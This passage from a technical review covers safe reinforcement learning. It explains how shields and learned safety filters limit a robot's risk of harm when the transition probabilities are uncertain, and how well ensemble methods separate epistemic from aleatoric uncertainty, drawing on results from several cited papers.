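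The number of trials needed depends on the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality, a common and simpler alternative, gives the same margin as Zheng and Ratliff's method, $\sqrt{L/2N}$ with $L = \ln(2/\tau)$. This margin does not depend on the observed rate. For the underpass, the upper end of the interval would be 15.6% after 100 trials and 6.3% after 1,000, so the shield would still block it. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that better intervals, together with knowledge of the model's structure, can reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 100.

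The company also needs all its intervals to be right at once. With ψ transitions in the model, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most ψτ. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are right in a model with 1,000 transitions, the company must set τ at 0.00005. The upper ends for the underpass then rise to 14.5% after 100 trials and 4.4% after 1,000.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats it as a special case of the robust Markov decision process, which allows the probabilities to come from any specified set.

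### The worst case and the violation budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues next compute the risk under the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow:

$$\beta(s) = \min_{a}\; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, \beta(s').$$

$\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals, and β is 1 in any state where the agent has already broken the rule. The agent picks the safest action, and an imaginary adversary picks the probabilities. The adversary's best choice is easy to compute by ranking the next states by danger and giving the worst ones as much probability as their intervals permit.

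In the alley example, suppose the probability of meeting a crowd is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.2. The worst-case risk is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.068, so the shield blocks a turn it would have allowed at the point estimate of 0.039.

The last step deals with accumulated risk. The agent starts each trip with a violation budget of p. Before acting, it declares how much of the budget it will carry into each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the budget for every next state s' is at least the required minimum, β(s'), and the worst-case average of the new budgets is no more than the current budget.

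Suppose the robot has a budget of 5% and the record of 1,000 trials for the underpass. In the worst case it breaks the rule with probability 0.0307, and a violation counts as a budget of 1. The budget b that remains after a harmless passage must satisfy

$$0.0307 \times 1 + 0.9693 \times b \le 0.05,$$

so b is at most 2.0%. A second underpass with the same record would need 3.07%. The robot can't simply take it, although it could randomise and take it with a probability of 65%, leaving no budget for later. Had the company known that the rate was exactly 2%, the robot would have kept 3.1% after the first passage and could have taken the second. Uncertainty about the first underpass has used up part of the allowance for harm.

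The advance declaration also avoids an impossibility result. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin flip sends the robot to one of two junctions, each with a turn that is certain to break the rule, and the limit is 50%. A robot that takes the bad turn at only one junction meets the limit. But its behavior at the first junction doesn't reveal what it would have done at the second, so the shield must block some robots that were within the limit. With an advance declaration, the robot commits to a budget of 1 at one junction and 0 at the other. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield accepts is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals and that, under mild conditions, the shield can accept every policy that is safe in this sense.

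### Two numbers in one guarantee

With confidence at least 1 − ψτ, every policy that follows the shield breaks the rule in the real environment with probability at most p.

The violation probability p applies to each trip, so at 5% the company should expect no more than 50 violations in 1,000 trips. The confidence level applies to the data collection. If the company built many models, each from fresh samples, at least 95% of them would contain the true probabilities. When a model doesn't, the error affects every trip made with it, and the company may have no limit on how often the robot breaks the rule. Adding the 5% violation probability to the 5% chance of such a model gives a valid upper bound of 10% on the chance that the first trip goes wrong, but this total doesn't separate the risk of a violation on a single trip from the risk of an error that affects them all.

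Changing either p or the confidence level can change what the robot may do. With the early record of 100 trials, raising p from 5% to 8% would open the underpass. So would lowering the confidence level from 95% to 76%, because the upper end of the interval would drop just below 5%. Lowering the confidence level would not open the market street, however far it was lowered.

### Experiments with robust shields

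Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for every pair of state and action and set the overall confidence at 95%. They compared the shield with one that used point estimates and another that used the true probabilities.

The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently let violations exceed the limit. The robust shield stayed within the limit at every sample size for which it could be built. It earned less reward when data were scarce, but its results approached those of the shield with the true probabilities as the samples grew.

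In a version of Pac-Man where the player's moves sometimes slip, the smallest sample sizes were too small to produce a robust shield to test. The intervals were so wide that even the safest policy exceeded the limit in the worst case, even though the limit allowed a 50% chance of being caught.

A record without violations is weak evidence of safety unless it is long. After ten clean trials, the upper end of a 95% interval for the probability of a violation is 31%, and it takes 72 clean trials to bring it below 5%. If a trip has 20 such steps and the model has 1,000 transitions, each step needs about 4,100 clean trials before the whole trip meets a 5% limit.

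A transition that never appears in the data may still be possible. One version of the shield therefore starts with a list of the transitions that can occur. The other assumes that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, and needs enough samples to rule out having missed any. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly finds that standard verification methods still apply when each transition's probability interval either excludes zero or shows that the transition is impossible.

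The tests are better at exposing a bad shield than at confirming a good one. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and results were averaged over three random seeds. A policy that broke the rule in 10% of episodes would complete 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five. For a limit as strict as 5%, the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

### Re-estimating while the agent learns

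A robot in a real town has no simulator in which to try every action thousands of times. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) describes a shield computed instead from the data that the agent collects as it learns. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. After every 1,000 episodes, the system updates its intervals for those probabilities and computes a new shield.

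Brorholt and colleagues compare two ways for a shield to use an interval estimate of risk. If an action has an estimated 10–30% chance of leading to an unsafe state and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows it. The robust shield can prevent the agent from gathering the evidence that would show an action's risk is within the limit. They write that the shield "cannot distinguish" actions known to be risky from those whose estimates are still too coarse.

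Their remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield on a random 5% of its steps and choose from all actions with equal probability. In two of the five test environments, agents that explored only within the shield missed better routes. But the random choice, like the shield, doesn't distinguish uncertain risks from known ones. A delivery robot doing this would try the market street as readily as the arcade, although it has much more to learn about the arcade.

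The shield prevented most crashes, but having to learn the probabilities lowered the agent's reward. In one task, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing. Policies trained without a shield crashed in 99.2% of episodes. Those with the adaptive shield crashed in about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield that had the true probabilities, but their average reward was 8.3, compared with 19.9 when the shield had the true probabilities.

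In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The shield mostly had to use its fallback rule, which allows only actions close to the least risky one. The agent had found an imperfect route early on and gathered plenty of data on it, so that route looked safer than less explored alternatives. The shield therefore kept the agent on it, even though a safer route may have existed.

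In the table of routes, this happens if the robot can choose only between the arcade and the market street. The shield blocks both, so the fallback compares their worst cases, 31% and 14%, and sends the robot down the market street, which is known to be harmful.

Repeated estimation also makes the stated confidence less reliable. The interval method that Brorholt and colleagues use by default has no confidence guarantee. Another method they test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, divides an accepted error of 10% among the transitions but not among the successive updates. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, identify a similar mistake in earlier work on verification. An interval that is right 95% of the time at one fixed sample size is right less often if an algorithm keeps recomputing it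 and stops when the result looks good.

With ten planned updates, a simple fix is to allow each one a tenth of the accepted error, but this widens the intervals. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously at all sample sizes. Their verification tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool.

### Does a two-number guarantee keep the limits apart?

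A robust shield has separate settings for uncertainty and harm but combines the two in its decisions. It applies a single worst-case limit on harm, which becomes stricter as uncertainty grows. The confidence level sets how much extra harm the shield assumes for a given lack of data, so this allowance has a clearer meaning than a hand-picked weight. However, the shield doesn't cap uncertainty, so a route with an interval of 0–4.9% passes just as one with an interval of 4.7–4.9% does. When it blocks an action, it gives the same output for the market street as for the early underpass.

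The missing label would be easy to add. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) already applies the three-way interval test to the states of a model. A shield could apply it to actions by computing the best-case risk as well as the worst. The market street is harmful because its risk is 10% even in the best case, while the early underpass, with a best-case risk of 0.24%, is undetermined. Brorholt and colleagues already have software for both calculations, but they use the two in alternative shields. Over a long trip, the label would show that a lack of data caused a block, but not which of many transitions the company should investigate.

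*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) comes closer to having two limits. Its agent learns from fixed records and tries to improve on an existing policy. A robust shield forbids actions whose worst-case risk is too high. A second rule covers pairs of state and action that appear in the records only a few times, at most three or seven depending on the task. For these, the agent must copy the existing policy, so it may still take the action as often as that policy did, provided the shield allows it. The algorithm therefore treats the two kinds of pair differently, although it puts them into one set. The separation is incomplete, because a shortage of records can also make the shield forbid an action.

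Their experiments show what a harm limit adds to an uncertainty limit, since the unshielded version of the algorithm has only the rule about rare pairs. They ran each test 1,000 times on four tasks. With small datasets, the shielded version generally did better both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. On the largest task, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the shielded version's worst 1% of runs beat the unshielded average at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded agent avoided the holes even with few records, but it didn't reach the goal until it had more.

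## How do learned safety filters treat situations outside their training data?

A shield like those in the previous section needs a list of states and a count of how often each one follows another. A robot that steers by camera has no such list, because it rarely sees the same image twice. Its designers can instead train a neural network to predict what will happen. They then use the predictions to build a safety filter, which checks each action the robot proposes and replaces it with a safer one when needed. The difficulty is that the network makes a prediction for every action, including those unlike anything in its training data.

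### How a filter comes to approve a dangerous action

A world model is a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state changes after an action. The filter runs the model forward to check whether an action leads to trouble. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how this can go wrong with a simulated car that must keep out of two areas. The training data contain no drives into the second area. When the model simulates such a drive, its predicted images show the car jumping from the danger area to somewhere safe, so a filter that relies on this prediction approves the drive.

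World models often make familiar-looking predictions from unfamiliar inputs. If nearly all the states in the training data are safe, the predicted outcome of an unfamiliar action will usually look safe too. The filter can even miss a danger that the training data cover if the path to it passes through unfamiliar states.

A detector therefore has to check whether the data cover this action in this state, because it can't find these errors by looking for strange predictions. Seo and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on the car, using the same technique to estimate how common an input was in the data. The filter's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states, was 0.78 when the detector used only latent states and 0.93 when it used states and actions together.

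### Failures that have not happened yet

A robot can be past saving before anything has gone wrong. If it needs four metres to stop and is rolling towards a pedestrian three metres away, it has hit nobody, but no action will prevent the collision. Reachability analysis finds such states. The designer defines a margin ℓ that is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures, and the analysis computes

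$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\big\},$$

where z is the current state and z′ is the state that follows action a. V is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from z if it always takes the safest action. The rolling robot has a positive margin now but a negative V. The filter allows an action if V in the next state is above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest V.

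For a camera-guided robot, nobody can calculate V exactly. Seo and colleagues train a network to estimate it from runs simulated by the world model, so the world model's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

### Two failure sets and one margin

The UNISafe filter adds a measure of epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of five or ten small networks predicts the next latent state, with each network giving a mean and a spread. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when the networks' predictions differ and low when they match, even if each prediction has a wide spread.

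UNISafe then defines two failure sets:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{known}} = \{\ell(z) < 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{OOD}} = \{u > \varepsilon\}.$$

The first contains the failures that a classifier has learned to recognise from labelled examples. The second contains every step whose uncertainty is above a threshold ε, whether or not it would do any harm. A single margin joins the two sets:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\},$$

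where κ is a positive number that sets the scale of the uncertainty margin. This margin replaces ℓ in the equation for V, so a negative V now means that the robot can't avoid entering at least one of the two sets.

Taking the minimum is a milder form of folding than adding. In the four-route example, route D had a harm of 0.8 against a limit of 0.2, and the folded limit admitted it once its uncertainty fell. With a minimum, D's margin is −0.6 before and after the new data, because low uncertainty can't offset high harm. Route B has a margin of 0.1 for both harm and uncertainty, so it passes. UNISafe's margin therefore admits the same routes as two separate limits would, but a negative result doesn't show which limit was exceeded.

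### Choosing the uncertainty threshold

An ensemble's disagreement has no obvious unit, so Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, which uses past scores to choose a threshold with a known error rate.

For the delivery robot, the company would set aside 100 ordinary trips that it did not use for training. It would score each trip by the level of uncertainty that 95% of the trip's steps stay below, then set ε to the 96th smallest score. If the next trip comes from the same source as these 100, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 101 trips, so the chance that it is no higher than ε is at least 96/101, or just over 95%. The argument depends on the trips sharing a source, but not on how the scores are distributed.

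The guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar steps the filter misses. No calibration of this kind could limit those misses, since the company has no examples of what its data leave out. A stricter version, which scores each trip by its most uncertain step, produced thresholds so high that the filter missed many unfamiliar steps. In the car test, balanced accuracy was 0.94 at the calibrated threshold, 0.71 when the threshold was raised by 0.3, and 0.91 when it was lowered by 0.3.

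### Tests with a car, blocks and a tower

The main comparison is with LatentSafe, a filter of the same design that considers only known failures. In one car test, the data were 1,000 expert drives that kept well clear of an obstacle and 50 random drives. LatentSafe classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, LatentSafe kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%. Over all starting positions, the rates were nearly equal, at 98% for LatentSafe and 97% for UNISafe.

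UNISafe's advantage over LatentSafe was larger when the training data covered less. Without any random drives, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe's was 0.84. With 500 random drives, both reached 0.97. The second failure set therefore helped most when the first was incomplete.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tried the filters on two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning (RL) and one that imitated safe demonstrations. The harder setting varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

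| Policy and setting | Failures, no filter | Failures, LatentSafe | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| RL, harder | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Imitation, harder | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

With the imitation policy, LatentSafe did worse than no filter, presumably because its replacement actions relied on the same false predictions. UNISafe failed least often in every row but left more attempts unfinished. In the first row, it overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for LatentSafe.

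Two variants tested in the standard setting with the first policy help explain the result. The first was trained only on successful attempts, so every failure was unfamiliar to it. It failed 28% of the time, compared with 30% for a filter that avoided only known failures and 20% for one that avoided both known failures and unfamiliar situations. This suggests that neither limit can replace the other, although the success-only filter had half as much data. The second variant did not separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness. It failed 18% of the time, slightly less often than UNISafe, but left 28% of attempts unfinished because it also kept the arm away from steps that were merely noisy.

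Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with a MOPO-style penalty for uncertainty in its reward. It failed in 63% of attempts in the standard setting and 95% in the harder one. Adding UNISafe cut the failure rates to 26% and 36%. They tried only one penalty weight, so a different weight might have narrowed the gap.

The final test used a real robot arm and the game Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower without toppling it. The training data contained 720 attempts, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe, even though the researchers had set LatentSafe to intervene earlier to make the comparison fair.

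These results support including the unknown in the filter, but the comparison doesn't test whether the unknown needs its own margin. A filter that counts everything unfamiliar as a failure can also rule out safe actions. In the car experiment, the car could escape the obstacle by driving off the edge of the map, which was harmless but absent from the data, so the designers had to use the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A company wouldn't have that kind of information when its robot meets a harmless but unfamiliar street.

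### One penalty for leaving either set

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which collects new data while its filter is running, whereas UNISafe learns from a fixed set of records. The designer specifies which states are failures. For a pole balanced on a cart, a state is a failure if the pole tilts more than about 24 degrees or the cart goes beyond either end of the track. The limit on uncertainty comes from an ensemble, and the model counts as certain about an action when the entropy due to epistemic uncertainty is at most a threshold λ₁.

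The filter is itself a policy, and it learns inside the model from the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the state is safe and the model is certain,} \\ -\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The simulated run ends with the same penalty whether the pole falls over or the model's prediction becomes unreliable. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, that penalty is −100. If one action is certain to drop the pole and the only alternative leads somewhere unexplored, the filter does not favor the alternative, even though it might be harmless.

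The learned value Q has a concrete meaning. The expected number of steps before the system leaves one of the two sets is at least

$$\log_{\gamma}\!\left(\frac{1 - (1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}\right).$$

A value of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps, but it doesn't show whether the run is likely to end with a fallen pole or an unreliable prediction.

The design distinguishes uncertainty at a single step from uncertainty that accumulates over a simulated run. Small uncertainties can add up until a long run is untrustworthy, even though no single step crosses the threshold λ₁. The run then stops without a penalty.

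Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on the cart and on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten runs on each. It failed at most once per run on the cart, and on both tasks it had at most a hundredth as many failures as any of three other methods. The first of these methods limits expected cost, the second learns a filter without a model of the environment, and the third uses a similar model but no filter. The third earned the highest reward. Dyna-SAuR earned more than the other two on the cart and about as much as the cost-limiting method on the walker.

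The count leaves out the initial data, 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, which the designers gathered without safety limits. The comparison methods either received the same data or had an equal number of uncounted steps. As with UNISafe, no experiment gave the two kinds of failure different penalties, so the low counts are evidence for the filter as a whole.

### How the certain region grows

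In each round, Dyna-SAuR trains the model on all the data so far, trains a new filter inside the model, and then lets the agent act in the real environment for 40,000 steps under that filter. The new data make the model's predictions certain for more actions, so the next filter can permit more.

The cart's goal was near the end of the track, far from the initial data, so the first filters kept it from going there. Over successive rounds, the certain region spread towards the goal and the reward rose. The limits on tilt and position stayed the same, even though breaking them carries the same penalty as leaving the certain region.

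Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the model's predictions were accurate in the certain region. They compared predictions with the true outcomes over two grids of 6,561 states each, with 32 actions per state, for the models from the first five rounds. Every action in the certain region had a prediction error below 0.01. The region of accurate predictions was considerably larger than the certain region, so the filter still kept the agent away from actions that the model could predict well.

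The certain region grew more slowly for the walker, whose state has 17 dimensions, and the walker's performance levelled off. Eisele and colleagues identify this as a limitation. The filter keeps the agent within the certain region, but the method doesn't direct it to places where new data would extend that region most. The exploration floor in SBSRL is designed to do this.

### Uncertainty as a wider forecast

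Other filters widen the forecast where the model is less certain and then apply only a harm limit, without defining a separate set of unfamiliar situations. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) relies on a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Before each action, a Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over. For each later step, it predicts an ellipsoid large enough to contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the set of safe states and the last one lies within the backup controller's region.

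The ellipsoids combine randomness with lack of data, as 1R2R's risk score does. So when the shield blocks a path because an ellipsoid extends over the kerb, the ellipsoid's size doesn't show whether more data would lead the shield to allow it.

In ten simulated tasks, the agents left the safe states early on, while the model was still poorly calibrated, but never in the final evaluations. In the hopping robot task, the shield overrode the agent at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright without ever hopping forward. Goodall attributes this to the quality of the backup controller and the small region in which it was known to be safe. The shield can therefore override an action for reasons other than known harm or a lack of data about that action.

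Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, deal with surroundings that change in ways the robot can't observe directly, such as friction or the robot's own mass. Their model describes the way the world responds as a weighted sum of patterns learned in advance. It recalculates the weights from recent experience, so the robot can adjust to a wet pavement within a trip without retraining. The shield then scores each candidate action by

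$$\text{score} = \nu - 2L\,\Gamma,$$

where ν is the predicted safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. Γ is a bound on the prediction error, which an adaptive form of conformal prediction updates from recent errors, and L limits how fast the margin can change with the state. An action passes if its score is above zero. With L = 1 and a predicted margin of 30 cm, an error bound of 5 cm gives a score of 20 cm. If the pavement freezes and the bound rises to 20 cm, the score is −10 cm and the action fails.

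At any moment, Γ is the same for every candidate action. It responds when the world as a whole becomes hard to predict, but unlike an ensemble, it can't identify one unfamiliar action among several familiar ones. When no candidate passes, the shield takes the one with the highest score, which is the one with the largest predicted margin because Γ is the same for all of them.

The theory separates two sources of harm. The long-run rate of violations is at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where δ is the chance that an error exceeds its bound and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for occasions when the shield has no safe action to choose. With the δ of 2% used in the experiments, and no safe action available on 10% of steps, the bound is 11.8%. The lack of safe actions contributes 9.8 percentage points of that, which a better model would do little to reduce.

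Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with friction, mass and other properties between 0.3 and 1.7 times a reference value, then tested them outside that range with extra obstacles. Combined with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, the shield gave one of the better balances between reward and violations, even though the competing methods were given the true values of these properties. The full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps and lengthened episodes by up to 45%.

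### A filter with two constraints

UPSi is closest to the two-limit design. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as a predictive filter, which plans several steps ahead and looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the one the agent proposed. One constraint in the optimisation requires the plan to keep the system within the safe states, and a separate constraint requires it to stay where the model is certain.

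The filter measures certainty by the share of the predicted variance that comes from randomness:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

averaged over the dimensions of the state. Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance due to randomness and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance due to disagreement in the ensemble. The plan must keep G at or above a threshold. This is a relative measure. If $\sigma_E^2$ is 1, G is 0.9 where $\sigma_A^2$ is 9 and only 0.5 where $\sigma_A^2$ is 1, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept the same amount of ignorance on a noisy street and reject it on a quiet one.

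The harm constraint uses a tube around the planned path that is wide enough to contain every outcome that randomness could produce. Unlike Goodall's ellipsoids, the tube leaves out the ensemble's disagreement. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the true outcomes stay inside the tube, but only where the model is accurate. Elsewhere the tube could be in the wrong place, and checking whether it touches a pedestrian would be of little use. The uncertainty limit is therefore used to determine whether the harm check can be trusted.

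Even here, the two constraints aren't fully separate. Each plan must end in a region from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, and that region grows only by adding plans that met both constraints. If a plan fails to reach the region, either constraint may be the cause.

In tests on a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and drone, UPSi broke the safety limits less often than an older filter that used the same kind of ensemble without a certainty constraint. The difference was larger on the cart-pole and drone than on the pendulum, and the rewards were similar. The tested version used a simpler tube and soft constraints, which penalize violations but don't forbid them, so the formal guarantees don't apply.

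### What a log would have to keep

All five filters start with separate descriptions of harm and uncertainty. They combine the two at different points, so a designer would have to record different information for each filter to explain an override.

| Filter | Where harm and uncertainty meet | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | the lower of two margins | both margins along the predicted path |
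| Dyna-SAuR | one penalty for leaving either set | which set each simulated run left |
| Goodall's shield | the size of the ellipsoid | the part of the variance due to lack of data |
| Kwon and colleagues' shield | a subtraction from the predicted margin | the margin and the error bound |
| UPSi | the region where plans must end | which constraint failed |

UNISafe partly provides such a log. At runtime, it checks separately whether the next step's uncertainty is above ε and whether V is too low. If the uncertainty check fails, the reason for intervening is clear. If only the V check fails, the problem lies further ahead and could be either uncertainty or known harm, because V combines them. Seo and colleagues report how often the filter intervened but not how often for each reason. They also describe a version that stops and asks for help if even the replacement action is too uncertain.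 In the Jenga set-up, this version carried on when the target block had a new colour and halted when the camera image was very different from the training data.

The filter needs a combined V to make its decision. Training one V for harm and another for uncertainty may keep the reasons apart, but both can be positive when no action meets both limits. Suppose the robot must turn either into the market street, with a harm margin of −1 and an uncertainty margin of 1, or onto the footbridge, with a harm margin of 1 and an uncertainty margin of −1. The V for harm is 1 because it is based on the footbridge, and the V for uncertainty is 1 because it is based on the market street. Neither turn meets both limits, so the combined V is correctly −1.

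After the filter chooses its replacement actions, the designer can explain the decision by running the model along that single path and recording the lowest harm margin and the lowest uncertainty margin separately. On a single path, the smaller of these two numbers is the combined value, so the record agrees with the decision. The record should keep both numbers in their original units, because the scale factor κ can change which one is smaller. For example, if the harm margin is 0.05 and the uncertainty is 0.03 below its threshold, uncertainty is the closer limit when κ is 1, but harm is closer when κ is 2.

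## Can uncertainty and harm be measured independently?

A log of harm and uncertainty margins is useful only if each number measures the right thing. An uncertainty score can rise because the world is noisy rather than because the agent lacks knowledge. Harm scores can themselves be uncertain, because designers often can't write down everything that people object to and instead train a model of harm on demonstrations or ratings.

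### How an ensemble splits its uncertainty

Suppose M models each forecast the chance of an injury on a route. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in their forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_M$:

$$\text{epistemic} \approx H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average forecast and H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the aleatoric part, which is the unpredictability of the route under each model's forecast, averaged over the models. UNISafe applies the same calculation to its predictions of the next latent state.

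Every invented ensemble in the table forecasts an average injury rate of 5%, so the total is always 0.29 bits. The figures are rounded.

| Forecasts | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models: all 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Five models: 1%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 10% | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Five models: four at 0%, one at 25% | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Twenty models: 19 at 0%, one at 100% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

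The first row fits the well-documented hill road, and the last row fits the quarry lane, where the gate is either broken or sound. Five models can't produce the last row, because their forecasts can average 5% only if at least one is strictly between 0% and 100%, and the formula counts the uncertainty in that forecast as randomness. The third row shows the most disagreement possible among five models with this average, and even there the formula attributes only 43% of the uncertainty to lack of knowledge.

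Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) determined the range of this effect in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. In an ensemble of M models, the two estimates constrain each other when the aleatoric estimate is at most 1/M bits, which is 0.2 bits for five models. They proved this boundary for two possible outcomes and conjecture it for more. When all the models are very confident, the epistemic estimate must be smaller than the aleatoric one, however little data they were trained on.

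They also trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. The larger models were more accurate and better at recognising unfamiliar images, but the epistemic share of their uncertainty fell to about 20%. Adding models to the ensemble raised that share. So if a delivery company set its uncertainty limit at 0.1 bits and later switched to larger networks without recalibrating, the limit could become looser even without new data.

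Uncertainty and harm are more directly linked when both are calculated from the same forecasts. The average forecast is the harm estimate, and it also determines the total uncertainty, which the epistemic part can't exceed. If the models forecast an average injury rate of 0.1%, their epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.011 bits, however little relevant data they have. A limit of 0.1 bits would never stop the robot on a route with an average forecast below about 1.3%. The limit would therefore fail where the company needs it most, on an untested route that the models wrongly forecast to be harmless. Measuring uncertainty on a different prediction, such as where the robot will be next, avoids this link.

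### Do the two estimates rise and fall together?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all 12 methods that allowed the split, images with a high aleatoric estimate also tended to have a high epistemic one. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this explained a correlation of at most 0.45.

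If the rank correlation were exactly 1, any cap on the epistemic estimate would admit the same actions as some cap on the aleatoric one, so an uncertainty limit would in effect be a limit on noise. A weaker correlation can still make the limit block harmless actions. Suppose that ferry passengers delay the robot on half its trips across a square, at random and without harm to anyone. The delay carries 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. If 15% of that is wrongly counted in the epistemic estimate, the square exceeds a limit of 0.1 bits. More trips would not remove this error, so the limit would permanently bar the robot from the square, even after 10,000 trips had made it familiar.

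de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that correlation alone doesn't show that the split has failed. If noisy situations are also rare ones, two correct estimates have to rise together. Their test therefore changes one source of uncertainty at a time. They reduce the training data, which should raise only the epistemic estimate, and separately they swap labels at random, which should raise only the aleatoric one.

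An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet passed the epistemic half of this test. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of about 0.97 with the accuracy lost through missing data, and only 0.015 with the accuracy lost through swapped labels. Its aleatoric estimate responded correctly to the swapped labels, but it also correlated with the amount of data (0.947 in absolute value). The epistemic half matters more for an uncertainty limit, which uses only the epistemic estimate.

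The result was much worse for an ensemble of three models fine-tuned from a network already trained on other images. Their epistemic estimates were very small, and both estimates had correlations above 0.9 with the wrong source. All three models started from the same weights, which may be why they seldom disagreed. A company that adapts an existing network to its own robots would be in a similar position. The test also measures only averages over a whole dataset, while a robot has to judge one street at a time.

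Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, could check individual predictions. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outputs from a known random process, so they could calculate how uncertain a learner should be about each prediction. The team, which includes Mucsányi, found the correlation less severe than the 2024 benchmark had suggested. When epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible answers, the true values of the two kinds of uncertainty had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the estimates of an ordinary ensemble of neural networks. The correlation depends heavily on the method, and for one of the 17 methods it reached 1.00.

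The estimates could be inaccurate even when the correlation was low. Wizgall and colleagues compared the epistemic estimates with the true expected error from lack of knowledge and found rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.69. Most methods captured the spread of plausible answers better than the predictor's own bias. If all the models in an ensemble misjudge the footbridge in the same way, the ensemble will look certain. The tests covered only predictions of quantities, not of categories.

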